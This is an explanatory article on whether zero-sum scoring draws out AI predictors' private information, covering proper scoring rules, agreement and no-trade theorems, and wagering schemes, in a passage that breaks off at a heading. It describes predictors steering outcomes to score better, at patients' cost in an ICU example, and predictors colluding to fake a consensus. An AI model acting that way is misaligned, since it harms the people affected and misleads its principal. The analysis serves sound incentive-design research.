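# Can zero-sum scoring draw out what differently informed AI predictors privately know?

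## What is zero-sum scoring, and why might it leave private information hidden?

Zero-sum scoring rewards each forecaster with its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Suppose a health ministry asks two AI predictors, A and B, how likely a regulator is to approve a new drug this year. A has read the clinical trial report, and B has read the inspection record of the factory that will make the drug. Neither has seen the other's document. The ministry is the principal, meaning it asks for the forecasts and may act on them, and it wants a probability that draws on both documents. Some AI safety researchers recommend scoring such predictors against each other, but economic theory about betting suggests that the predictors might then withhold the evidence the ministry wants.

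### Scoring a single predictor

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80% was right, so the principal needs a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a reward. One obvious formula, which sets the score equal to the probability the predictor gave to what happened, encourages exaggeration. A predictor that believes the probability is 80% expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points if it reports 80%, and 0.80 points if it reports 100%.

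A proper scoring rule removes that flaw because reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Brier proposed the best-known example, the Brier score, in 1950. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) writes it as a penalty, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Subtracting the penalty from 1 makes higher scores better.

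A little algebra shows why honesty wins. A predictor that believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and the predictor cannot change it as long as the forecast has no influence on the event. If q is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report, 0.1825 for a report of 95%, and 0.25 for a report of 50%.

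The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Its expected value, q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), also peaks at p = q. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does: a predictor scores minus infinity if an event it gave zero probability happens. For this reason, Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call it less attractive as a basis for payment. Both rules are commonly used with AI. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the cross-entropy loss on which developers train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use the Brier score to grade AI agents on questions from the prediction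 market Polymarket.

### Who knows what

The trial report is A's private signal, meaning evidence that A has and B lacks. Suppose both predictors start with a 50% probability of approval. Suppose also that each document is encouraging in 80% of cases where the regulator will approve and 20% of cases where it won't, and that the tones of the two documents are independent given the ruling. If A's document is encouraging, Bayes' rule raises A's probability from 50% to 80%. This is A's posterior, its probability after seeing the evidence. If B's document is discouraging, B's posterior is 20%.

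A common prior is the shared set of probabilities from which the predictors start before they see their signals. Here it consists of the 50% and the agreed view of how reliable each document is. If A had started at 50% and B at 70%, they would have disagreed before reading anything, and there would be no common prior. The assumption is strong because all differences in belief must then come from differences in information, and none from different models of the world (*Data as Commodity*, 2025). This is often hard to believe of people, but it can be close to literally true of software. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, use the assumption to describe several copies of one language model that receive different context for the same question. In one of their tests, only one copy out of four, eight or twelve received a relevant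 medical abstract.

The theory also relies on the idea of common knowledge. Suppose the ministry tells A that the regulator meets on Friday, and separately tells B. Both know the date, but A cannot tell whether B knows it. If the ministry instead announces the date on a call with both of them, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that A knows it, knows that B knows it, knows that B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. A handshake on a bet likewise makes each side's willingness to bet common knowledge.

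### Scoring predictors against each other

Write s₁ for the score that a proper scoring rule gives predictor 1, s₂ for the score of predictor 2, and so on up to n predictors. The zero-sum score of predictor 1 is

s₁ − (s₂ + s₃ + … + sₙ) / (n − 1).

Every other predictor's score has the same form. In the total for the whole group, each s appears once with a plus sign and n − 1 times with a minus sign and a weight of 1/(n − 1), so the total is zero whatever happens. For the two predictors in the example, with forecasts of 80% and 20%, the Brier version gives these results:

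| | Drug approved | Drug not approved |
|---|---|---|
| A's own score (forecast 80%) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| B's own score (forecast 20%) | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| A's zero-sum score | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| B's zero-sum score | −0.60 | +0.60 |

Kilgour and Gerchak proposed the formula in 2004, before it was used in AI safety, in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, as a way to reward the better forecasters in a group. Chun and Shachter write the same rule with the average taken over everyone, including the predictor itself, which only shrinks all the scores by the factor (n − 1)/n. Subtracting the rivals' scores preserves the incentive to be honest as long as the rivals' forecasts don't change. A's report does not enter B's score, so A still does best by maximising its own score.

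This formula matters for AI because a predictor may be able to reduce the term q(1 − q) by influencing the outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes a recurring proposal in AI safety to build systems that only predict and never act. It also describes the problem that once somebody acts on a forecast, the forecast becomes one of the causes of what it describes. A predictor that optimizes only for accuracy then gains by making the world easier to predict. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that reserves extra care for patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of exactly 70% withholds the care and gives the predictor an expected Brier penalty of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Any higher forecast triggers the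 care and gives a penalty of more than 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The most accurate available forecast is therefore the one under which the most patients die. Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors for a separate forecast under each possible action, and to score them against each other. If they hold the same beliefs, a more predictable ward raises all their scores equally, and the subtraction cancels the gain. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists zero-sum competition as a potential solution where several predictive models act on the same population.

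### The argument that information will stay hidden

The table describes an even-money bet in which A wins 0.60 points from B if the regulator approves the drug and loses 0.60 to B if it does not. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* lists multiparty betting among the applications of its scoring formula.

A, at 80%, expects to win 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36 points. B, who puts the chance of rejection at 80%, also expects to win 0.36. They cannot both win on average, because their scores add up to zero. If A learns that B is at 20%, and they share a common prior, A can infer that B's document was discouraging and as reliable as its own. The two signals cancel, so A returns to 50% and its expected gain falls to zero.

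A is worse off if B is better informed. Suppose B's document points the right way 90% of the time rather than 80%. With honest reporting, B's expected penalty is then 0.09 and A's is 0.16, so A expects to lose 0.07 points on every such question, whatever its own document says. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) states the general result, crediting Holzmann and Eulert, that under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster that has extra information and uses it optimally expects a better score than one that lacks it. A predictor that suspects its rival knows more would therefore prefer not to take part.

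The worry can be set out in steps.

1. A zero-sum score is in effect a bet, since whatever one predictor gains its rivals lose.
2. If the predictors share a common prior, a rival's willingness to take the other side is evidence that the rival has seen something unfavourable.
3. Once every predictor allows for this, no bet that rests on private signals alone looks profitable to both sides, and at least one of them declines.
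4. A predictor that declines to bet on its signal does not act on it, and an onlooker who sees only the refusal cannot tell what the signal was.
5. Zero-sum scoring may therefore leave private signals hidden.

Economists have proved versions of the claim that such bets fail. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025), for instance, credits Aumann with showing in 1976 that if people share a common prior, they cannot make a trade that is common knowledge. These results depend heavily on the common prior. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) shows that without one, there is some trade the parties would agree to.

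The inference from refusing a bet to hiding a signal is less secure. A bettor can decline to bet, but a predictor that the ministry has instructed to answer must give some number, and the theorems about betting do not by themselves settle which number it will choose. They also do not settle what the predictor knows about its rival when it chooses. In the example, A gave up its expected gain because it had learned B's forecast. If the ministry collects sealed forecasts, A must choose its number without knowing B's.

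### Three things "disclosure" can mean

The conclusion that signals stay "hidden" is also ambiguous, because a signal can be revealed in several ways, and a scoring scheme may achieve one without the others.

In the narrowest sense, A discloses its signal when its forecast reflects that signal. If A forecasts 80% instead of its starting 50%, a ministry that knows the prior and the reliability of trial reports can infer that the trial report was encouraging, even if nobody else learns anything.

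Disclosure can also mean that A's signal reaches B, either because A passes on the document or because B sees A's forecast before making its own. If each predictor received only its own Brier score, A would lose nothing by handing over the trial report. Under zero-sum scoring, B's expected penalty once it holds both documents is about 0.118, compared with 0.16 for A, so A loses about 0.042 points on average by sharing the report. This loss is unrelated to refusing bets, and it occurs even though A's best forecast is still an honest one.

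The ministry cares most about the pooled forecast, which is the probability that a rational observer would hold after seeing both documents. Aggregation is the process of reaching it. Suppose both documents are encouraging and both predictors honestly report 80%. Each document alone makes approval four times as likely as rejection. Together they make it sixteen times as likely, so the pooled forecast is about 94%, but the average of the two reports is still 80%. If A and B had read the same document, the ministry would have received the same two reports, and 80% would have been the correct pooled forecast. Honest forecasts can therefore leave some of the group's knowledge unused unless the ministry knows how much the evidence overlaps. If it does know, it can calculate the 94% from sealed forecasts, and neither predictor has to learn what the other read.

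Hudson did not establish which of these kinds of disclosure zero-sum scoring produces. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probability of each outcome, so there is no private signal to reveal or withhold, and the paper leaves relaxing that assumption to future work. Hudson adds that this gap matters less when both predictors are inside the same model. That is reasonable if they also receive the same inputs, but the copies that Luo and colleagues describe share one set of weights and read different documents. Running copies this way preserves private signals and also provides the common prior that the argument from betting requires.

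## What do the agreement and no-trade theorems prove?

The claim that bets on private signals fail rests on two groups of theorems. Agreement theorems limit what rational people with a common prior can believe once their beliefs are common knowledge. No-trade theorems limit which bets such people will accept. Both use a model of private information from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), and the central proofs are only a few lines long.

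### Aumann's agreement theorem

In this model, a state of the world is a complete description of everything relevant, including what each person has observed. Each person has a partition, which divides the possible states into non-overlapping cells. When a state occurs, the person learns only which cell contains it.

Suppose there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. Predictor A's partition is {1,2}, {3,4}, and predictor B's is {1,2,3}, {4}. Both forecast an event E that happens in states 1 and 4. If the true state is 1, A learns that the state is 1 or 2 and gives E a probability of 1/2. B learns that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives E a probability of 1/3.

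A predictor knows something if it is true in every state in the predictor's cell. A fact is common knowledge between A and B if it is true in every state in a set C, which we build from the cell A has learned. We add every state that B would consider possible in any of that cell's states, then every state that A would consider possible in any of the resulting states, and so on until the set stops growing. In the example, A's cell {1,2} leads to B's cell {1,2,3}, which leads to A's other cell {3,4}, so C contains all four states.

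The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. To prove it, suppose it is common knowledge that A's posterior for E is a and B's is b. Because the set stopped growing at C, C consists of whole cells of A's partition. A's posterior is a in each of these cells, so for each cell K,

p(E and K) = a × p(K).

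Adding up over all of A's cells in C gives

p(E and C) = a × p(C).

C also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same addition gives p(E and C) = b × p(C). Therefore a = b. The proof needs the common prior so that both calculations use the same p.

The posteriors in the four-state example differ (A's is 1/2 and B's is 1/3), so they cannot be common knowledge. Aumann used this example to show that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. A knows that B is at 1/3, because B would be at 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2. B knows that A is at 1/2, because A is at 1/2 in every state. But B cannot rule out state 3, where A would not know whether B was at 1/3 or at 1.

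### Reaching agreement by exchanging forecasts

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) studies what happens when two people with a common prior keep telling each other their current probabilities. In the four-state example, with state 1 true, the exchange runs as follows.

1. A announces 1/2. A would have announced 1/2 in any state, so B learns nothing.
2. B announces 1/3. In state 4 B would have announced 1, so everyone can now rule out state 4.
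3. A still considers states 1 and 2 possible and announces 1/2 again. In state 3 A would now have known that E had not happened and would have announced 0, so B can rule out state 3.
4. B is left with states 1 and 2 and announces 1/2.

A announces the same number twice, but only the second announcement gives B any information. The final 1/2 is also the pooled forecast, because A and B could not have told state 1 from state 2 even if they had shared everything they knew.

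The general argument is similar. With finitely many states, announcements can rule out more states only finitely many times. Once announcements rule out no more states, the posteriors are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of forecasts could be the start of a rational exchange that leads to agreement. The only exception is a sequence in which one party announces exactly 0 or 1 and the other then disagrees. In one example, the two parties announce 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4. So a ministry that watched two predictors repeat the same 25% to each other could not conclude that they had nothing left to learn.

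Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two parties need to exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages for their forecasts to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much they know. For example, two predictors need at most 1,000 messages to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases.

The proof tracks the average square of the latest forecast. When B hears A's forecast and updates, B's new forecast uses both B's own evidence and everything B can infer from A's forecast. The average square rises by exactly the average squared gap between the two forecasts. As long as the forecasts are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message adds at least δε². The average square of a probability cannot exceed 1, so disagreement this large must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

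The messages can also be very short, since the bound stays of the same order if each party announces only whether its forecast is above, below or close to what an onlooker would believe. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Aaronson gave a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate ideal Bayesian ones, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε⁶, and he called it impractical.

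### Agreement without the answer

None of these results guarantees that the agreed forecast is good. Suppose A sees one fair coin and B sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Each predictor gives a match a probability of 1/2 whatever their own coin shows, so their announcements reveal nothing and they will keep announcing 1/2 forever. If they pooled what they saw, they would know the answer and forecast either 0 or 1.

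*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses this example to show that predictors can agree without being accurate. Competition doesn't contribute to the failure, because an honest report of 50% gives each predictor its best expected score whether the ministry scores them separately or against each other. To get the answer, the ministry would have to ask a different question, such as what each coin shows.

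Exact cases of this kind are rare. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong uses dice to show why. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results are the same. Both estimates stay at 1/6 forever. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that a six comes up 17.0% of the time and the other numbers between 16.4% and 16.8%, a person who rolls a six announces 17.0% and reveals the roll. Forecasts reveal the evidence in this way only if the predictors report very precisely and know exactly what each number implies. Rounded to whole percentages, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0% all become 17%, and most of the information is lost.

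In another example from the same review, a coin is biased 90% towards either heads or tails, with both biases equally likely at the start. The coin is flipped twice, and two people each see one of the flips at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the chance of a heads bias at 90%. When one announces this, the other moves to about 94%, because the first person may have seen a different flip. They then agree on 94%. Saying which flip they saw would have led them to 90% if it was the same flip, or to about 99% if they saw different flips.

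Frongillo and colleagues found that such failures can't happen when the signals are substitutes, meaning that learning one is worth less to somebody who already has the other. The documents in the drug example are substitutes, because the trial report lowers the expected Brier penalty by 0.09 for somebody who has read neither document, but by only about 0.042 for somebody who has read the inspection record. The coins are complements, because seeing A's coin doesn't lower the penalty for somebody who has seen neither, but lowers it by 0.25 for somebody who has seen B's.

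The theorem requires the substitutes condition to hold for every set of signals that a conversation could leave open. If it does, and a quarter of the average squared gap between the two forecasts is at most ε, then the average squared distance between each forecast and the pooled forecast is at most 10ε^(1/3). Perfect agreement therefore implies perfect aggregation, but the guarantee for approximate agreement is weak. A bound of 0.01 requires ε to be one billionth, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.006 percentage points between the forecasts. Kong and Schoenebeck proved a related result for signals that are independent once the outcome is fixed, as the two documents are in the drug example.

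This theorem averages agreement over all the signals the predictors might have received. If both documents are encouraging, A and B each start at 80%. This match does not count as agreement, because their forecasts would have been far apart if one document had been discouraging. After they exchange forecasts, both move to the pooled forecast of 94%.

### Why a pure bet cannot attract both sides

The proof about bets sums over cells in the same way as the proof about beliefs. Let X be the amount B pays A, negative when A pays B. Suppose it is common knowledge that neither side expects to lose, and let C again be the set of states that the two cannot jointly rule out.

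- In each of A's cells within C, the expected value of X is zero or more. The average over all of C is therefore zero or more.
- In each of B's cells within C, the expected value of −X is zero or more. The average of X over all of C is therefore zero or less.

Both can hold only if the average of X over C is zero. An average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if every one of them is zero. So A's expected gain is zero in each of its cells in C, and B's is zero in each of its own.

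Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, showed that if two people share a prior and know what kinds of evidence the other might have, merely discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example that shows the reasoning at work. A wins one dollar from B if an event happens and pays B one dollar if it does not. There are five possible states of the evidence, with these prior probabilities:

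| Evidence | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

A can tell only whether the evidence is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5}, and B only whether it is in {1}, {2,3} or {4,5}. Suppose the evidence is 3. A then gives the event a probability of 2/3 and B gives it 1/3, so both like the bet. A knows only that the evidence is 3 or 4, but can work out that B would accept in either case. B would put its own chance of winning at 2/3 if the evidence is 3 and at 5/9 if it is 4. A therefore seems to learn nothing new from B's acceptance.

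Each side's refusals give the other a reason to refuse, starting at the two ends of the table. With evidence 1, B knows that the event has an 80% chance and refuses. If A sees {1,2} and B accepts, A can infer that the evidence is 2, where the event has only a 25% chance. So A refuses whenever it sees {1,2}. At the other end, A refuses when it sees {5}, so B should refuse when it sees {4,5}. The bet can then go ahead only with evidence 3, where the event has an even chance and the bet is worth nothing to either side.

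How much an onlooker learns from this depends on what bettors do when they are indifferent. Suppose indifferent bettors accept, and the onlooker sees each bettor's answer separately. If both accept, the evidence is 3. If only A accepts, it is 4, and if only B accepts, it is 2. But if both are even slightly averse to risk, they refuse in every case, and the onlooker learns nothing. Both results are compatible with neither side expecting a gain.

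Tirole (1982) drew the same distinction for markets in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*. In a purely speculative market, gains and losses add up to zero and nobody uses the market to insure a risk they already carry. Tirole proved that if traders share a prior and draw correct inferences from the price, risk-averse traders do not trade. Risk-neutral traders may trade but expect to gain nothing. A predictor that maximises its expected score is risk-neutral about that score, so it belongs to the second group.

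Tirole gives the example of a seminar speaker who states a proposition and offers to bet that it is true. Only people with a counterexample in mind would accept, so the speaker should not want to offer the bet. But a listener who is eager to accept reveals that there may be a counterexample, even though no money has changed hands.

### What Milgrom and Stokey assumed

Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem covers much more than pure bets. It applies to people who own things, have different tastes and may want insurance. The assumptions are these:

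- There are finitely many states, and every trader gives each of them a positive probability.
- All traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral, and prefer more of each good to less.
- The private signals carry information about events that affect the traders' wealth or tastes, but have no direct effect on either.
- Before the signals arrive, the traders have already made every worthwhile trade that depends on those events. Any further trade of this kind would leave somebody worse off.
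- The traders agree on how likely each signal is, given each of those events. They may still disagree about how likely the events themselves are.
- When they consider a new trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that everyone likes it at least as much as no trade.

Under these conditions, everyone is indifferent between the new trade and no trade. If all traders are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

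Suppose it were common knowledge that nobody would lose from the trade and that somebody would gain. Then, before receiving their signals, the traders could have signed a contract to make the trade if the state turned out to be in C and to do nothing otherwise. That contract would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off, which contradicts the assumption that no such improvement was possible.

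The fifth assumption is weaker than a common prior, because the earlier round of trading already let traders bet on any disagreement about the events. Predictors under zero-sum scoring usually have no such round. If they start with different probabilities, they may still have bets to make, so the argument against betting needs the full common prior in their case.

### Prices can move without any trade

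The same paper shows that private information can become public without anyone trading on it. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if the market reopens after the signals arrive, it has an equilibrium in which price changes reveal everything that the traders' signals jointly show about the events.

In the drug example, suppose that a claim paying one dollar on approval and a claim paying one dollar on rejection both cost 50 cents at first. Both documents are then encouraging, which happens in 64% of cases where the regulator will approve the drug and 4% of cases where it will not. In the revealing equilibrium, each old price is multiplied by the matching percentage, so the new prices have a ratio of 16 to 1, or about 94 cents to 6 cents. Nobody wants to buy or sell at these prices, so the price moves from the prior to the pooled forecast without any trades.

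Milgrom and Stokey also proved that, under slightly stronger assumptions, price changes "swamp" each trader's own signal in any equilibrium. A trader who saw the price changes could forget their own signal and still reach the same posterior.

This is the strongest reason not to conclude that information stays hidden when no one trades. But the theorem proves only that a revealing equilibrium exists, and does not explain how the market reaches it. The blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that assuming rational expectations removes the need for a theory of how prices form, because it lets every trader calculate the equilibrium price. Milgrom and Stokey asked how information gets into prices if informed traders do not trade, and why anyone would gather information that brings no profit. They thought only a model of price formation could answer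 these questions.

In the matching-coins example, there is by the theorem an equilibrium in which the price of a claim on a match goes to one dollar when the coins match and to zero when they do not. But there is also an equilibrium in which the price stays at 50 cents, and since neither trader has any reason to move it, it is hard to see how the market would reach the first one. Zero-sum scoring has no market price, so the ministry has only the predictors' reports and its method of combining them.

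### Trade can happen without disclosure

People can also trade without revealing their signals. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* gives an example with the same structure as the matching coins, except that the two traders have different priors. An asset pays 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Trader 1 initially puts the probability of a match at 1/3, and trader 2 puts it at 2/3. Seeing one coin changes neither probability, so trader 1 always values the asset at −1/3 and trader 2 always values it at 1/3. These values are common knowledge, and trader 2 buys. Someone watching the sale learns nothing about either coin.

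The paper's main theorem identifies the kind of private information that prevents such trades whatever the traders' priors are. Suppose that, for some threshold, a trader would know in some states in C that the asset's value is above it, and in other states in C that the value is below it. That trader's valuation must differ between those states, so neither the valuation nor a trade that depends on it can be common knowledge. If the asset has a different value in every state, the converse also holds, so without such a trader, a trade is common knowledge under some priors.

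If an insider always knows the asset's true value, nobody should want to trade with the insider, even if their priors differ. The documents in the drug example only shift the odds of approval without making the outcome certain, so they do not prevent trade between predictors with different priors.

The protection can also disappear as people talk. One example in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* adds a fifth state, in which trader 1 would know the asset's value for certain. At first, the added state rules out a commonly known trade. But once trader 1 announces a different value, everyone can exclude the fifth state, and the two traders return to the coin example, where they disagree forever.

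### Assumptions that an AI evaluation might break

The theorems about bets rest on four assumptions that may not hold when a principal scores AI predictors against each other.

- **Voluntary participation.** Tirole's proof starts from the fact that a trader who expects to lose can stay out of the market. A principal that demands a forecast from every predictor takes that option away.
- **A common prior.** Models from different developers may not have one. Aumann noted that his own theorem could count as evidence against the assumption, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He added that they may simply suspect each other of systematic errors.
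- **Common knowledge of rationality.** Each predictor has to know that its rival reasons correctly, that the rival knows the same about it, and so on. It also has to know what kinds of evidence the rival might have seen. In the table with five states of evidence, a predictor that checks only whether its rival would accept still takes the bet.
- **No outside money.** In the proof for a pure bet, A's expected gain and B's have to cancel out. If the principal adds a subsidy, both can expect to gain.

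## Do predictors report what they know when forecasts are sealed and refusal is impossible?

If a principal requires every predictor to answer and keeps the forecasts sealed, predictors cannot infer anything from each other's willingness to bet. A predictor that maximises its expected zero-sum score then reports exactly what it believes, as long as the forecasts do not affect the outcome.

### Why honesty beats every other report

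Suppose A reports p, B reports r, and the outcome is y. A's zero-sum score is s(p, y) − s(r, y). A knows neither r nor y when it chooses p, so it averages over both, given what the trial report says:

E[s(p, y)] − E[s(r, y)].

A's choice of p affects only the first term, because A cannot change B's sealed report or the regulator's ruling. The best p is therefore A's posterior, as it would be without a rival. Every other report gives a strictly lower expected score whether B is honest, lies or picks numbers at random, so reporting the posterior is strictly dominant. The proof does not require a common prior, and A does not have to know what B has read or whether B is rational.

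The argument still works if B's report is related to the outcome, as it will be if B knows something. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that a principal can add any function of the rivals' reports and the outcome to a predictor's score, or subtract it, without weakening the incentive to be honest. But if the ministry divided each predictor's score by the total of all the scores, the divisor could differ between approval and rejection, and predictors would shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

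A's 80% already allows for what B might have read. If A's document is encouraging, there is a 68% chance that B's is too, which would make the pooled forecast 94.1%, and a 32% chance that B's is discouraging, which would make it 50%. Weighted by those chances, the two forecasts average 80%. A careful bettor would move away from this average because a bet happens only when the other side accepts it. A compulsory score applies whatever B has read, so A has no reason to give either case extra weight.

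To see the size of the incentive, suppose that the inspection record never arrives and B, knowing nothing, reports 50%. A's signal puts approval at 80%. With honest reports, A's expected Brier penalty is 0.16 and B's is 0.25, so A expects to gain 0.09 points and B to lose 0.09. If A reports p instead, its expected gain is

0.09 − (p − 0.8)².

Hiding the signal by reporting 50% reduces the gain to zero, and exaggerating to 95% reduces it to 0.0675. B has the same incentive, although it expects to lose at least 0.09 points whatever it reports. Only reporting 50% keeps its expected loss to 0.09.

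When forecasts cannot affect the outcome, honesty does not depend on the assumption in Hudson's main proof that all predictors know the true probabilities.

Honest reporting depends on each predictor acting alone. Chun and Shachter proved that a group containing some but not all of the predictors can gain by coordinating whenever its members disagree. Suppose A believes the probability is 80%, B believes it is 20%, and both compete with a third predictor, C. If A and B agree to report 50% each, their combined Brier penalty is 0.50 whatever the regulator decides, compared with 0.68 if they report honestly. Their combined zero-sum score rises by 0.09 points at C's expense, and the ministry sees a consensus that does not exist. With only two predictors, coordinating this way gains nothing, because there is no one else to take points from.

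### What changes when a predictor can refuse

Now suppose B may decline to answer and receive a score of zero. B expects to score −0.09 if it takes part, so it declines. When B had to answer, the size of this expected loss did not affect which number it reported.

With more predictors, one refusal can lead to another. Suppose four predictors have signals that point the right way 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and all four know this. Their expected zero-sum scores are as follows:

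| Reliability of signal | Expected Brier penalty | Score if all four take part | Score if only the best two take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | +0.113 | +0.070 |
| 80% | 0.16 | +0.020 | −0.070 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.047 | – |
| 60% | 0.24 | −0.087 | – |

The two weakest predictors leave. The 80% predictor was making a profit only because of them, so it leaves too, and the best predictor has nobody to compete with. The ministry therefore loses useful evidence. If the two best signals are independent given the outcome, combining them would reduce the expected penalty from 0.09 to about 0.075.

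This is Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem applied to participation. Equally reliable predictors would each expect a score of exactly zero and be indifferent about taking part. The theorem gives no reason for a predictor to misreport when it has to answer.

### Wagering and the assumption of fixed beliefs

In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak discuss when forecasters would join voluntarily, and they allow the organiser to pay each forecaster a subsidy set in advance. In *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, Johnstone (2007) compares their forecasters to gamblers who bet at fixed odds and choose their stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

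The original rule gives everyone the same stake. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, let each participant choose a wager m as well as a forecast. A participant's profit is

m × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by their wagers).

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose more than their wager. If all wagers are equal, the profits match those of Kilgour and Gerchak's rule up to a constant factor. Wagers also remove an advantage of using false names. Under the original rule, a developer that enters an informed model twice against two rivals increases its expected gain by a third. Under the wagering rule, splitting one wager between two names does not change the developer's expected gain.

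Lambert and colleagues proved that honest participants in this scheme never expect to lose. This is compatible with the no-trade theorem because the proof evaluates everyone's score using the participant's own belief. In the example, B believes 50%, so B would calculate an expected penalty of 0.34 for A's forecast of 80% and 0.25 for B's own, and would expect to win 0.09 points. If B shared A's prior, B would realise that A's forecast reflects evidence, and would expect a 50% forecast to lose 0.09 points. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge in their 2008 paper that their participation result requires some condition of the no-trade theorem to fail. They suggest that people bet in practice because they have different priors, are overconfident, or face traders who know little.

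The same group later studied participants who do share a prior. In *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) assumed that people also enjoy betting, which gives some a reason to take part despite an expected loss. The wagering rule can then make honesty slightly unprofitable.

In their example, one player knows nothing and bets one unit for fun. Another always knows the outcome and bets ten. The third either has proof that the event will not happen and bets ten, or has weak evidence that it will and bets nothing. The rule gives the uninformed player's forecast slightly more weight when the total wager is large, which happens only when the event will not occur. The uninformed player therefore does best by reporting about 49%, although they believe the probability is 50%.

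The bias shrinks at least in proportion to the number of participants. It disappears if wagers do not depend on what participants have learned, so a principal can avoid it by requiring everyone to answer with the same fixed stake.

### What counts as refusal for a trained model

A trained model can refuse only if its output format or its owner lets it. If the ministry's software always reads one probability from the model's output, an answer of 50% counts as a forecast. A model that answers 50% when its evidence supports 80% forgoes the 0.09 points.

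Training by gradient descent does not create a refusal option either. It adjusts A's parameters in whatever direction raises A's score. Those parameters have no effect on B's score, so subtracting B's score leaves the adjustments unchanged, and A still learns to forecast better even if it loses on average.

If both predictors share one set of parameters, the developer has to treat the rival's forecast as fixed when computing each adjustment. Otherwise the two adjustments would cancel, because the scores always add up to zero. Hudson used this method in a toy environment. One version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to make the same model produce two different forecasts. Accuracy improved about as much as when the two forecasts were identical. But these forecasts differed because of noise, so the experiment did not test predictors that hold different evidence.

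If the ministry does allow abstention, its effect depends on how the ministry scores it:

- **A score of zero** leads a model to abstain whenever it expects to do worse than its rivals' average.
- **The score of a forecast equal to the prior** removes the attraction. A model with posterior q gains (q − prior)² on average by answering honestly, so abstaining never pays. The ministry has to know the prior to do this.
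- **Cancelling the question for everyone** can distort the forecasts of the models that do answer. If B answers only when the inspection record is bad, A's forecast counts only in those cases, and A does best by reporting the probability of approval given a bad record.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn when to abstain. Luo and colleagues designed a wagering scheme that compares each model only with the others, so an honest forecast is a model's best strategy whatever it believes about its rivals. The scheme also charges each model in proportion to the square of its wager. The best wager is then proportional to the model's expected advantage, and is zero if the model expects none. However, the payouts no longer balance exactly, and the organiser may have to cover a deficit. The designer can cap this deficit at an amount that does not grow with the number of models.

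In their test, only one of four copies received a medical abstract. A small network attached to each copy learned, from that copy's payouts alone, to wager a lot when the copy had the abstract and almost nothing when it did not. Weighting the forecasts by these wagers gave 87.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for equal weights and 87.6% for a copy that always had the abstract.

Luo and colleagues trained only the wagers and left the forecasting models unchanged, so their experiment shows that models can learn to abstain but does not test whether they learn to be honest. Under strict zero-sum scoring, learning to abstain would lead to the chain of refusals described above. Luo and colleagues expect models to keep participating, because changes in models and questions should prevent any model from learning exactly when its rivals are better.

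### Honest forecasts still have to be combined

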